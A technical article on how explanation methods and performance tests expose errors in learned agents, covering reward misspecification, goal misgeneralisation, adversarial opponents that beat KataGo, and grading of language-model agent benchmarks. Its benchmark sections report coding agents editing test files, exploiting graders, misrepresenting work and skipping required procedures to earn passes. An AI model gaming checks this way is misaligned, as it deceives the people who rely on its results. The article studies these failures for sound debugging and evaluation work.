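# Limits of explainability for finding errors in learned agents

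## What counts as an error in a learned agent

A learned agent is a system that chooses a sequence of actions by a rule acquired in training. Examples include programs that play video games from the pixels on the screen, many robot controllers, and the language-model systems that write and repair software. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the agent scores well, so no programmer writes the rule down, and a person who reads the numbers learns almost nothing about what the agent will do. An engineer who suspects a mistake therefore cannot look for it in the code, as they could with an ordinary program.

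Researchers have responded by building explanation methods, which give a human-readable account of why an agent acts as it does. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, reviewed 189 studies of these methods, most from a span of about five years. Much of the demand for them comes from the need to find errors. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, cite a survey of deployed systems in which the main users of explanations were engineers debugging a model. How well the methods serve those engineers depends first on what counts as an error.

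### A delivery robot

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. Take a robot that carries parcels from the mailroom of an office building to people's desks. At every step it receives an observation (a camera picture, its position, the address on the parcel) and takes an action, such as driving forward, turning or setting the parcel down. Its policy is the rule that picks the action in each situation. The designers also write a reward function, which scores each step: say 10 points when a parcel comes to rest at the right desk, minus 1 for a collision, and 0 otherwise. The return is the total of those points over an episode, one run from start to finish, and it usually counts later points for less:

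G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a delivery at step 20 adds 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.2 points, and the same delivery at step 60 adds about 5.5. A collision at step 5 subtracts about 0.95. Chance affects every run (people step into the corridor, doors stick), so training aims for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the runs the policy might produce, weighted by probability.

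This procedure doesn't include what the designers want, which is for mail to reach people promptly and for nobody to get hurt. That is the intended objective, and the reward function is their attempt to express it. Bekkemoen says people need explanations because of the gap between the two, which exists because designers often cannot write the real downsides of deployment as a formula, so the return leaves them out.

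For conventional computer systems, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as a departure from correct service. A failure can occur because the system did not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The paper uses "error" for a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, and "fault" for the cause of that state. In a neural network, one can seldom identify the wrong internal state, so the looser everyday sense of "error" as a departure from a standard is more useful. For a learned agent, that standard can be the specification of its code and hardware, the score that a competent policy would reach, or the intended objective.

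### Five sources of error

A bug that gives the robot its position from one step earlier is a fault in the training code or the sensors, and it is an error against the specification, whatever the robot then does. Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021), in *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, examined 761 questions and bug reports from programmers and found 27 faults specific to such programs, in 11 types, including missing the end of an episode and updating the wrong network. Such faults don't always do visible harm. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, corrupted observations, actions and rewards on their way between simulated tasks and the training program. Of 728 corrupted runs that passed two checks on the learning curve, 723 produced policies that scored no more than three standard deviations below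 fault-free ones. Their tasks were simple, with frequent rewards, and they warn that faults may do more harm with camera images, long tasks or real robots.

A robot that jams itself in a narrow doorway lacks skill. This counts as an error because a better policy would earn a higher return in the same building. An agent can also lose skill when its surroundings change. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) flipped the visual input of an agent that normally crossed an obstacle-filled landscape with ease, and it got stuck near the edge of the map.

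A shortcut is a cue that correlates with success in training but does not cause it. In the robot's training building, one timer opens the fire doors and switches on the corridor lights, and the robot learns to drive on whenever the lights are on. Its return there is excellent, but in a building with separate switches it rams closed doors. The designers wanted a robot for any building, so the policy was wrong by the intended objective from the start, but the score shows this only when the lights no longer indicate whether the doors are open. Real image classifiers also learn shortcuts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite a hip-fracture detector that relied on the type of scanner used.

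The robot's reward function is also flawed. It gives 10 points whenever a parcel comes to rest at the right desk, so a robot that lifts the parcel and sets it down again gets another 10. If the first delivery comes at step 20 and each repetition takes two steps, the return over an endless run is about 411. A robot that fetches a new parcel each time, at 40 steps a round trip, gets about 25. A reward is misspecified when it scores some unwanted behaviour above wanted behaviour, which can be recognised only by comparing it with the intended objective. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) counts a model as exploiting the reward when its misspecified reward is high and its true reward is low. This test is hard to apply outside the laboratory, because designers who had a formula for the true reward would have trained on it.

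Agents that write code regularly receive undeserved reward, because their reward usually depends on passing hidden software tests. A task is typically accepted for training after a check that the reference solution passes the tests and the original code fails them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) notes that this check shows an agent can earn the reward, but not that the reward is right. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that agents in one training system edited the test files at rates of 2.4 to 19.4 percent before the developers added defences. In 2.5 percent of cases, a grading program applied the reference solution itself, so the reward no longer depended on the agent's work. Both faults produce undeserved reward, but the grader's is an ordinary coding mistake that a programmer can fix without considering what the agent has learned.

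Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. Suppose the hole in the robot's reward function is closed, but every parcel in training happens to go to the last desk in a corridor. The robot may learn to drive to the last desk. In a new office, it then avoids every chair but drives past the addressee and leaves the parcel with a stranger. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this error in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

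Shah and colleagues found a starker case in an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When paired with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though each mistake brought a negative reward that was included in its observations. Under their definition, an agent pursues an unintended goal if it has the capabilities the intended goal requires but its behaviour fits some other goal. This use of "goal" does not imply that the agent has an inner wish.

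| Source of error | Return in training | Return in an unfamiliar building | Standard it departs from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in code or sensors | Often normal | Often normal | Specification |
| Insufficient skill | Low, or high only in familiar conditions | Low | Score |
| Shortcut | High | Low where the cue misleads | Intended objective, then score |
| Misspecified reward | High | High | Intended objective |
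| Goal misgeneralisation | High | Low where the goals part | Intended objective, then score |

The borders between these kinds of error are not sharp. "Last desk in the corridor" is also a cue that accompanied success, and Langosco and colleagues note the resemblance to classifiers that use unreliable features. The cases can be usefully distinguished by what the robot does when the cue fails. A robot that relies on the corridor lights crashes on its way to the right desk, while one that relies on the last-desk cue drives smoothly to the wrong one. The designers' intention can settle other doubtful cases. For example, one flaw that Rachum and colleagues propose to plant in test agents is a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, which would make the robot's delivery at step 20 worth less than a billionth of a point. This is a fault in the code if someone mistyped the number, but a mistake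 in what the designers asked for if they chose it.

### Noticing, locating, diagnosing, repairing

Avižienis and colleagues describe fault removal as verification, diagnosis and correction, followed by a second verification to make sure the correction broke nothing else. With learned agents, it helps to separate noticing that something is wrong, locating it, diagnosing the cause and repairing it, because a method may be good at one of these tasks and useless for the next.

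Nikanjam and colleagues give an example from a programmers' forum. A developer was training an agent to balance a pole on a cart, and the reward stuck at a mediocre level. The developer could see the problem just by looking at the numbers. Another user explained the cause, which was that the program never made the agent try random actions, so the agent had no way to discover better ones.

An error can be located without being diagnosed. Gou and Lu recorded every step at both the simulated environment and the training program, then compared the two records. In all 585 corrupted runs where they did this, the comparison identified the step and field of the first wrong value. An engineer who learns that the robot's position was stale at step 4,012 still has to find out whether a slow connection or an indexing mistake was the cause.

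*Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) proposes a formal method of diagnosis. Given a policy, a simulator and a series of observed states, the method measures how likely the policy, acting in the simulator, would have been to produce those states. If that likelihood is at or below a set threshold, something has failed, and a diagnosis is an explanation that fits the observations and identifies the root cause. Intermittent faults are harder to diagnose than persistent ones, and missing observations may leave several possible diagnoses. The method suits a robot that sometimes turns right when commanded to turn left. It would not flag the robot that lifts and drops one parcel all day, because that robot does exactly what its policy and the simulator predict.

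The right repair depends on the cause of the error. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) observes that when an agent plans with a learned model of its surroundings, a better model would fix incompetence, but if the agent's estimate of reward is biased, the same improvement would make it plan more competently towards the wrong goal. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels. Varying the addresses might similarly reduce the robot's last-desk habit. But training the robot in more varied buildings would not stop it lifting and dropping parcels as long as the reward function rewards that in every building. Even a correct diagnosis may not be enough. Rachum and colleagues, who have yet to run their benchmark, expect that a coding agent told exactly what is broken will sometimes still fail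 to restore full performance.

### What an explanation leaves out

An error is a departure from a standard, and someone has to supply that standard, because an explanation only describes how an agent decides. Suppose a robot earns 10 points each time it sets a parcel down at the right desk, and it lifts a delivered parcel and sets it down again. A perfect explanation method would report that this was the quickest way to earn another 10 points. That account would be true and complete without identifying an error. The designers wanted one delivery per parcel, but that fact is not in the network or the reward function, so no description of either will contain it.

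Software testers call a version of this the oracle problem, which Avižienis and colleagues describe as deciding whether a test's outputs satisfy the conditions under test. According to *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), when a system gives recommendations without reasons, people can judge them only by outside information, such as accuracy figures, and by their own expertise. They still need both when the system gives reasons. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether a shortcut relies on a spurious cue ultimately takes domain expertise.

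An explanation can fail to help someone find errors in four ways. It may be unfaithful, meaning it does not match what produces the agent's behaviour. It may cover too few situations. The reader may misread it. It may also be faithful, broad and well understood, but nobody has a standard of correct behaviour to compare it with.

Evidence for most of these comes from Adebayo and colleagues, who studied image classifiers rather than agents. They trained models on X-rays and dog photographs with a planted cue (a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background) and compared them with models that ignored the cue. Methods that score each part of a picture by its importance sometimes gave unfaithful explanations, raising a false alarm by highlighting the cue in models that did not use it. On pictures without the cue, the explanations gave no conclusive sign that a model depended on it. The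 robot's owner would have the same problem if the explanations came only from the training building, where lights and doors always agree. The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, to judge whether a classifier was fit for use. None of the three explanation methods was effective for participants who had not been warned about possible cues.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews studies of people who make decisions with advice from an AI system. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation that agrees with a person's intuition tends to confirm what they already believe, while one that disagrees is easy to explain away. They exclude debugging from this claim, so it applies here only as a warning about how people may misread explanations. Rachum and colleagues predict a related problem in debugging, where a method reports something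 true about a broken agent that is not the cause of the failure, and the person repairing the agent pursues it.

An explanation can still expose an error when the reader already knows what a sound reason looks like. Nobody needs a written specification to see that a lit corridor is a poor reason for driving at a door. Fok and Weld allow for this case, in which the explanation clearly conflicts with what the reader expected. They also describe tasks where explanations are more useful, such as solving a maze, where a drawn path lets anyone check that a way out exists without solving the maze themselves. Adebayo and colleagues found that several methods detected a planted tag or stripe when the researchers knew what to look for, though the methods did worse with the blur. Results with human participants were weaker. Even those who had heard about the possible cues succeeded only when the cues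 were visible, and with only one kind of method, which tests a model's dependence on a concept the user names.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanation methods may detect shortcuts nobody has named in advance. It tests the methods by comparing their explanations of models with and without the shortcut. This is informative about the methods, but it relies on the clean model as the standard for what counts as an error, and the owner of a single robot seldom has a faultless version to compare it with.

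The reply is sound, but it doesn't refute the argument, because it assumes a reader who already has a standard for judging the agent's reasons. How much the reply helps therefore depends on the agent. Most people know what a sound reason for driving through a doorway is, but far fewer could give one for choosing a particular setting of a cooling plant. Designers often turn to training in cases where they could not write the right rule themselves.

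## What performance measurements find and miss

Someone who cannot judge an agent's reasons can often judge its results. The owner of a cooling plant run by an agent, for example, can read the electricity meter. It therefore makes sense to measure an agent before trying to explain it, once someone has chosen a result worth measuring.

### Averages and the runs behind them

Performance is usually measured as the average return over many episodes. This average is uncertain for two reasons that are easy to confuse. One policy earns different returns in different episodes, and the same training program produces a different policy from each new random seed, the number that fixes its chance choices. Running more episodes reduces only the first uncertainty. The owner of one finished robot needs many episodes with that robot, but an engineer who wants to know whether a change to the training program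 helped needs many training runs, because a single good run may be luck.

Suppose the engineer trains the delivery robot eight times, and the eight policies average 25, 25, 24, 24, 24, 23, 23 and 4 points. The mean is 21.5 and the standard deviation is 7.1. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) gives the common formula for a 95 percent confidence interval around such a mean:

μ ± 1.96 × σ/√n

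Here μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation and n the number of runs. For the eight robots, the interval is 21.5 ± 4.9, or 16.6 to 26.4. The standard deviation describes how much the runs differ, while the interval describes how uncertain the mean is. Neither describes these robots well, since seven learned to deliver parcels, one did not, and none scored close to 21.5.

With so few runs, the interval may be wrong. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computed several kinds of 95 percent interval from 10 runs of a standard learning method on a small navigation task, then compared them with the mean of 250 runs. Four of the intervals did not contain that mean. One that makes very few assumptions did, but intervals of that kind stay extremely wide even with many runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) ran several methods 100 times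 each and repeatedly sampled small sets of those runs. It found that published median scores, which were based on 5 to 20 runs, could be far too high or too low. Considerable uncertainty remained even with 50 runs.

The same paper favours the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results and has much narrower intervals than the median. For the eight robots it is 23.75. It is steadier for comparing two training methods, but it leaves out the robot that scored 4, which an investigator looking for errors should examine first. With only eight runs, it is easy to print all the scores.

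Averaging over episodes can also hide a failure. A collision lowers the robot's return by at most 1 point. If the robot hits someone in one of every hundred episodes, its average return of about 25 falls by no more than 0.01. When returns vary by a couple of points between episodes, detecting that drop would take well over 100,000 episodes. Counting collisions or checking the lowest-scoring episodes would reveal the problem far sooner.

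### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the robot completes 300 test episodes without a collision. If its chance of a collision in each episode is p, and the episodes are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would turn up only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

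The test therefore cannot rule out a failure rate as high as about 1 percent per episode, or about 100 failures in 10,000 uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 300 episodes cannot establish that. For any test with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of episodes. A single collision in the 300 episodes would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

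Lowering the bound on the failure rate to one in 10,000 episodes takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure, which is 208 days of continuous driving at ten minutes per episode. A robot whose true failure rate is one in 10,000 would pass the 300-episode test 97 times out of 100.

The calculation also assumes that the test episodes resemble later use. Results from 300 deliveries on quiet Sundays are weak evidence of how the agent will perform on a busy Monday morning. If a simulator and policy contain no randomness and the tester uses only five starting positions, 300 episodes amount to five tests. Somebody also has to recognise failures when they occur, which can be hard when the score is good.

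### A high score without the intended result

In the Atari game Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey. Punching monkeys also earns points, and an agent that stays at the bottom and punches can earn more points than an agent that climbs. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents on the game's own reward. The agents scored fairly high on a scale that compares them with random play and with human players, but the researchers also measured level completion and found that these agents did not complete the level.

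A more precise score would not have revealed this, because an agent could score higher simply by punching more. Finding it required measuring something other than the reward. The researchers then added a reward for progress towards the joey, along each floor and upwards, and agents trained with it completed the level every time.

For the robot that lifts and drops one parcel all day, the equivalent measurement is the number of different parcels that reach their addressees. Such a measure can be as incomplete as the reward. In a skiing game where the player should pass between pairs of flags, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the skier's distance from the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between them, so the researchers had to reward speed as well. Someone who measured only the skier's position relative to the flags would have counted stopping there as a success.

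Performance is easy to measure in the game Kangaroo because the documentation states the aim and a program can check whether a level is complete. On-time delivery is nearly as easy to measure. Whether anyone gets hurt is harder to measure because injuries are rare, so testers have to use substitutes such as near misses.

### Searching for failures

When failures are rare, a tester can search for them instead of waiting for them to occur. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a program called STARLA to do this. It looks for what they call functional faults, in which the agent enters an unsafe state regardless of its reward. They distinguish these from reward faults, in which the return falls below a set threshold. A driverless car that ignores stop signs may arrive early and earn a high reward, so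 a search for low returns alone could miss it.

The tests of STARLA used two standard tasks. In Cart-Pole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and a fault occurs when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre of its track. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and a fault occurs when it crosses the left edge.

1. **Collect episodes.** For Cart-Pole, the researchers ran the agent 1,500 times from random starting states and added 611 episodes from its training, favouring the later ones. Of these 2,111 episodes, 733 contained a fault.
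2. **Group similar states.** For each action the agent has a Q-value, its estimate of the return that will follow. STARLA divides every Q-value by a chosen width d and rounds up. Two states s₁ and s₂ belong to the same group if ⌈Q(s₁,a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂,a)/d⌉ for every action a. In Cart-Pole this reduced about 250,000 states to 1,035 groups.
3. **Train a fault predictor.** A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learns to predict from the groups an episode passes through whether it contains a fault. It was right about 97 percent of the Cart-Pole episodes set aside for checking.
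4. **Rate the episodes.** STARLA favours episodes with a low return, a high predicted chance of a fault, and low certainty. Certainty is the average gap between the probability of the action the agent chose and that of its second choice.
5. **Make new episodes.** The program cuts a promising episode at a random point, finds another that passes through the same group of states, and swaps their endings. This needs no simulation. Less often, it slightly changes one state, such as the angle of the pole, and lets the agent continue from there in the simulator.
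6. **Select and repeat.** The best episodes on each measure go forward to the next generation, for up to ten generations. An archive keeps every episode that passes a threshold on at least one measure.
7. **Replay the results.** A spliced episode may be impossible, so STARLA runs the final candidates in the simulator. If the agent departs from the recorded action, the program substitutes the recorded state for the actual one, and it discards the episode if the agent still chooses differently.

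Given the same number of simulated episodes, STARLA found more faulty ones than random testing did. In Cart-Pole, with 5,441 episodes, STARLA found 2,367 faulty ones on average and random testing found 1,789. In Mountain Car, with 2,948 episodes, the figures were 466 and 390. These episode totals exclude the initial random episodes. Counting them reduces STARLA's lead from 32 to 25 percent in Cart-Pole and from 19.5 to 11 percent in Mountain Car.

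The search's lead over random testing is real, but these agents failed often. Random testing found a fault in about a third of Cart-Pole episodes and an eighth of Mountain Car episodes, so a dozen runs would probably have exposed either agent. Zolfagharian and colleagues expect real agents to fail much less often. If an agent failed once in 10,000 episodes, 1,500 random runs would most likely contain no failure, and the predictor would have to learn from whatever failures occurred during training. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the search would help with agents that rarely fail, where it is most needed. The researchers acknowledge that random testing may do better when simulation is fast and needs little computation.

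A search for faults does not show how often an agent fails in ordinary use, so a tester who needs a failure rate still has to sample ordinary use. STARLA found 2,367 faults in 5,441 episodes, but this does not mean that the agent fails 43 percent of the time, because the program chose episodes that were likely to fail.

### Opponents trained to find a weakness

If an agent shares its environment with other players, a second learned agent can search for its errors. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it explores possible continuations before each move. The amount of exploration is measured in visits. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

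The researchers trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could only make legal moves. It could not read the numbers inside KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position, and it did this to predict KataGo's replies when planning ahead. The opponent first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

The first opponent beat KataGo in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, the opponent lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a second opponent against the patched program. This one led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, and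 72 percent of 50 games at 10 million visits. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This opponent is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. A Go expert among the researchers learned its strategy against KataGo from its game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 percent of games. KataGo's playing strength did not reveal this weakness, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited it before, even though enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019.

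An ordinary player may never come across such a ring, so the weakness hardly matters to someone who wants a practice partner. It matters more for an agent whose failures would profit somebody, such as an automated trading program. A win rate against a trained attacker measures how badly an agent can fail when someone is trying to make it fail, but not how often such failures happen without an attacker.

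An agent that wins every test game after a repair may still lose to a different attacker. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from ring positions to fix its weakness. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023, which puts the 95 percent upper bound on its win rate at about 6 percent. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 visits. The 6 percent bound applied only to the original attacker.

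*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, and new attackers beat all of them. The first was extra training on ring positions, which newer versions of KataGo had already received. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo learned to resist. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table gives the paper's results, except for the 27 percent figure, which comes from *Beyond the Board*, a plainer summary of the same work.

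| Defended program | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
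| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

With the defences, attacks generally needed more computing power than they had against the undefended KataGo, and the separately trained attacker almost stopped winning once the nine-round program explored more moves. But that attacker had used less than 5 percent of the computing power spent on the defended program, and the attacker in the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, used 6 percent. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power. A tester who reruns an old attack and sees it fail therefore learns only about that attack, and the useful test is to train a new attacker against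 the final version.

Such tests take a lot of computing. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that needs less, MADRID, which searches for varied game situations in which the agent does badly, without training an opponent.

### Passing grades for language-model agents

Benchmarks for language-model agents usually report the share of tasks the agent passed. A grading program decides whether each attempt passes, so its mistakes and loopholes affect the score. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined 3,810 attempts that had received full credit, from 29 combinations of model and benchmark. A program first scanned the record of each attempt for warning signs, such as use of the code's version history, contact with outside websites, or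 access to files the grader relies on. A judge then labelled the pass as legitimate, unearned through reward hacking, or unearned for some other reason.

The hacking label requires direct evidence of three things. The attempt must contain a concrete way of bypassing or manipulating the evaluation, or a deliberate misrepresentation. The agent must have chosen this knowingly, unless the act is deceptive by nature. The act must also have affected the grade or been intended to affect it. This is a sensible standard for accusing a model of cheating, but an estimate of what the agent can do should exclude every unearned pass, whatever the agent's intent.

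Agents may also reach the right result in the wrong way. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas in which 27 to 78 percent of reported successes ended in the correct state but broke the required procedure. Such violations include more than exploiting the grader. For example, an agent might issue the correct refund without first checking the customer's identity. How much a violation matters depends on why the procedure exists, but a pass rate based on final states does not reflect it. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* proposes checking recorded scores against the saved actions, the grading code and repeated runs. These checks can also catch a pass that the benchmark's own grader fails to reproduce.

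Repeated runs also matter when a model passes a test without cheating, because it may fail the same test on another try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, and with four tries they could solve every family. Their average was 85.8 percent when they had to answer all the variants in a family correctly across repeated tries. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

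Some of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right on 97 percent of independent tries will be right four times in a row only about 89 percent of the time, so the single-try figure misleads anyone who plans to use the model repeatedly. The effect is larger for agents, because they take many steps, while the exam consists of single questions. An agent with a 97 percent chance of success at each of 20 steps, and no chance to recover from a mistake, would finish only about 54 percent of its tasks.

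Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. This makes the exam harder for models than a random selection of easy questions would be, so the results don't estimate everyday error rates. They do show where errors remain, with visual perception accounting for 73 percent of wrong answers. Extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text.

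### Untried situations and unknown causes

The robot that relies on the corridor lights could complete 30,000 episodes in its training building without a collision, and its owner could correctly conclude that the failure rate there is below one in 10,000. That figure wouldn't apply to a building where lights and doors work separately. More episodes in the first building wouldn't reveal the problem, because none would include a lit corridor with a closed door.

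Searching covers more situations than sampling, but only within the changes somebody has built into the search. STARLA can tilt the pole a little further, but it would not introduce a different kind of track. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents that normally play Pong well do no better than random play when the opponent's paddle is invisible. A tester who never thinks of hiding the paddle will miss this failure.

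Measurements also do not identify the cause of a failure, even when they describe the failure precisely. Zolfagharian and colleagues used the faulty episodes from STARLA to train decision trees that predict when the agent fails. The resulting rules were highly accurate. One covers episodes in which the cart is near the right-hand edge and the pole leans sharply to the right. The agent then has to push right to keep the pole up, which sends the cart off the track. An engineer could use the rule to trigger a warning, but it does not explain why the agent let the cart drift so close to the edge. The engineer needs to know that to decide whether to change the reward, the training conditions or the network.

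A well-chosen experiment can at least rule out a cause. KataGo's developer had suggested that the ring weakness came from the convolutional network, which might evaluate groups of stones by a local rule that fails on large ones. The vision transformer also lost to the ring attack, so Tseng and colleagues rejected that explanation. They suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program only faces an opponent that evaluates positions as it does, but they have not tested this.

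Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, but at the 26th a few channels differed sharply. Training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. This gives an investigator a place in the network to start looking, which the win rates could not provide, but it doesn't yet explain the mistake.

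## How the main explanation methods work and which errors each can show

A failure count can show that the delivery robot drives into closed doors. The right fix depends on whether the robot fails to detect the door, detects it but predicts no penalty for hitting it, or has never learned to brake. Engineers use explanation methods to look for such causes in what an agent responds to, what it predicts and what it does. They can apply most of the methods below to a finished agent, which Bekkemoen calls post hoc explanation, but reward decomposition normally has to be part of the training.

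### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture that marks the parts of an input that most affect the agent's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for agents that play Atari games from the screen. They blurred one small region of the current frame, ran the network on the original and the blurred version, and measured how far its output moved. They then repeated this across the frame. The blurred frame is

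I′ = I × (1 − M) + B × M

Here I is the original frame and B is a blurred copy of all of it. M is a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it, and the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. The saliency of the point is

S = ½ × [(u₁ − u′₁)² + (u₂ − u′₂)² + …]

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the network's raw scores for each action on the original frame, and u′₁, u′₂ and so on are the scores on the blurred one. The network converts these scores into probabilities in its last step. The frames were 80 pixels square and the researchers tested every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 256 blurred versions per frame. They preferred blurring to covering a region with a grey square because a square adds edges and colour of its own, and the network may react to those.

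Suppose the robot faces a closed door in a corridor with a ceiling lamp on. Its raw scores for driving, stopping and turning are 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5, which gives driving a probability of 82 percent. Blurring the lamp changes the scores to 1.0, 2.6 and 0.5, and the probability of driving drops to 15 percent. Blurring the door instead changes the original scores only to 2.9, 1.1 and 0.5.

- Saliency of the lamp: ½ × (2.0² + 1.6² + 0²) = 3.28
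- Saliency of the door: ½ × (0.1² + 0.1² + 0²) = 0.01

The map highlights the lamp but not the door, so anyone who knows why a robot should stop at doors can see that this one is using the lamp as a shortcut.

Greydanus and colleagues planted a similar flaw. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each game frame that encoded the move a strong player would make, then trained agents to predict that player's moves. Control agents got the same training with random hints. All the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, highlighting the hint pixels for the agents that had useful hints.

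The method also helped with agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the player clears a maze of dots while avoiding ghosts, the map showed that several partly trained agents responded to the emptied corridors but not to the ghosts. Greydanus and colleagues had to examine the reward function to find a likely cause, which was that being caught by a ghost gave a reward of zero. A caught agent still loses the points it would have collected afterwards, but apparently that signal was too weak to learn from.

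As the ball approached, the map for a strong Pong agent was bright around the agent's own paddle and almost dark at the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that beats this fully predictable opponent. That is a claim about what would happen against other opponents, which a map of games against this one cannot confirm.

A dark region doesn't prove that the agent ignores what is there. Suppose the robot judges whether the lights are on from the brightness of a plain floor. Blurring a patch in the middle of that floor leaves it just as bright, so the scores don't change and the saliency is zero, even though the robot depends entirely on the lighting. This may partly explain why Adebayo and colleagues had more trouble with a blurred background than with a tag or a stripe in their classifier studies. The map can also miss two lamps if either is enough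 to keep the robot driving, because blurring one leaves the other visible.

The method can also miss an agent's use of memory, because it blurs only the current frame and the Atari agents carried information from frame to frame. A robot that read the address when it picked up the parcel may show no response to the label later, so its map would look like that of a robot that always drives to the last desk. Greydanus and colleagues tried shrinking the agent's stored memory by 1 percent instead. The effect in Pong and Breakout was greatest just before the ball met the paddle, though they note that the agent might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

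Bright regions can also be misleading. The formula uses raw scores, which the researchers chose because they gave sharper maps. If blurring a region raises all three of the robot's scores by 2, the saliency is 6, higher than the lamp's, but the probability of each action doesn't change.

No saliency map would show that the reward is misspecified for the robot that lifts and drops one parcel all day. The map would highlight the parcel and the desk, as expected for a robot that delivers properly.

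### Counterfactual states

A saliency map may highlight the lamp without showing which of its features matter. A counterfactual state shows this because it is a slightly altered situation in which the agent would have acted differently.

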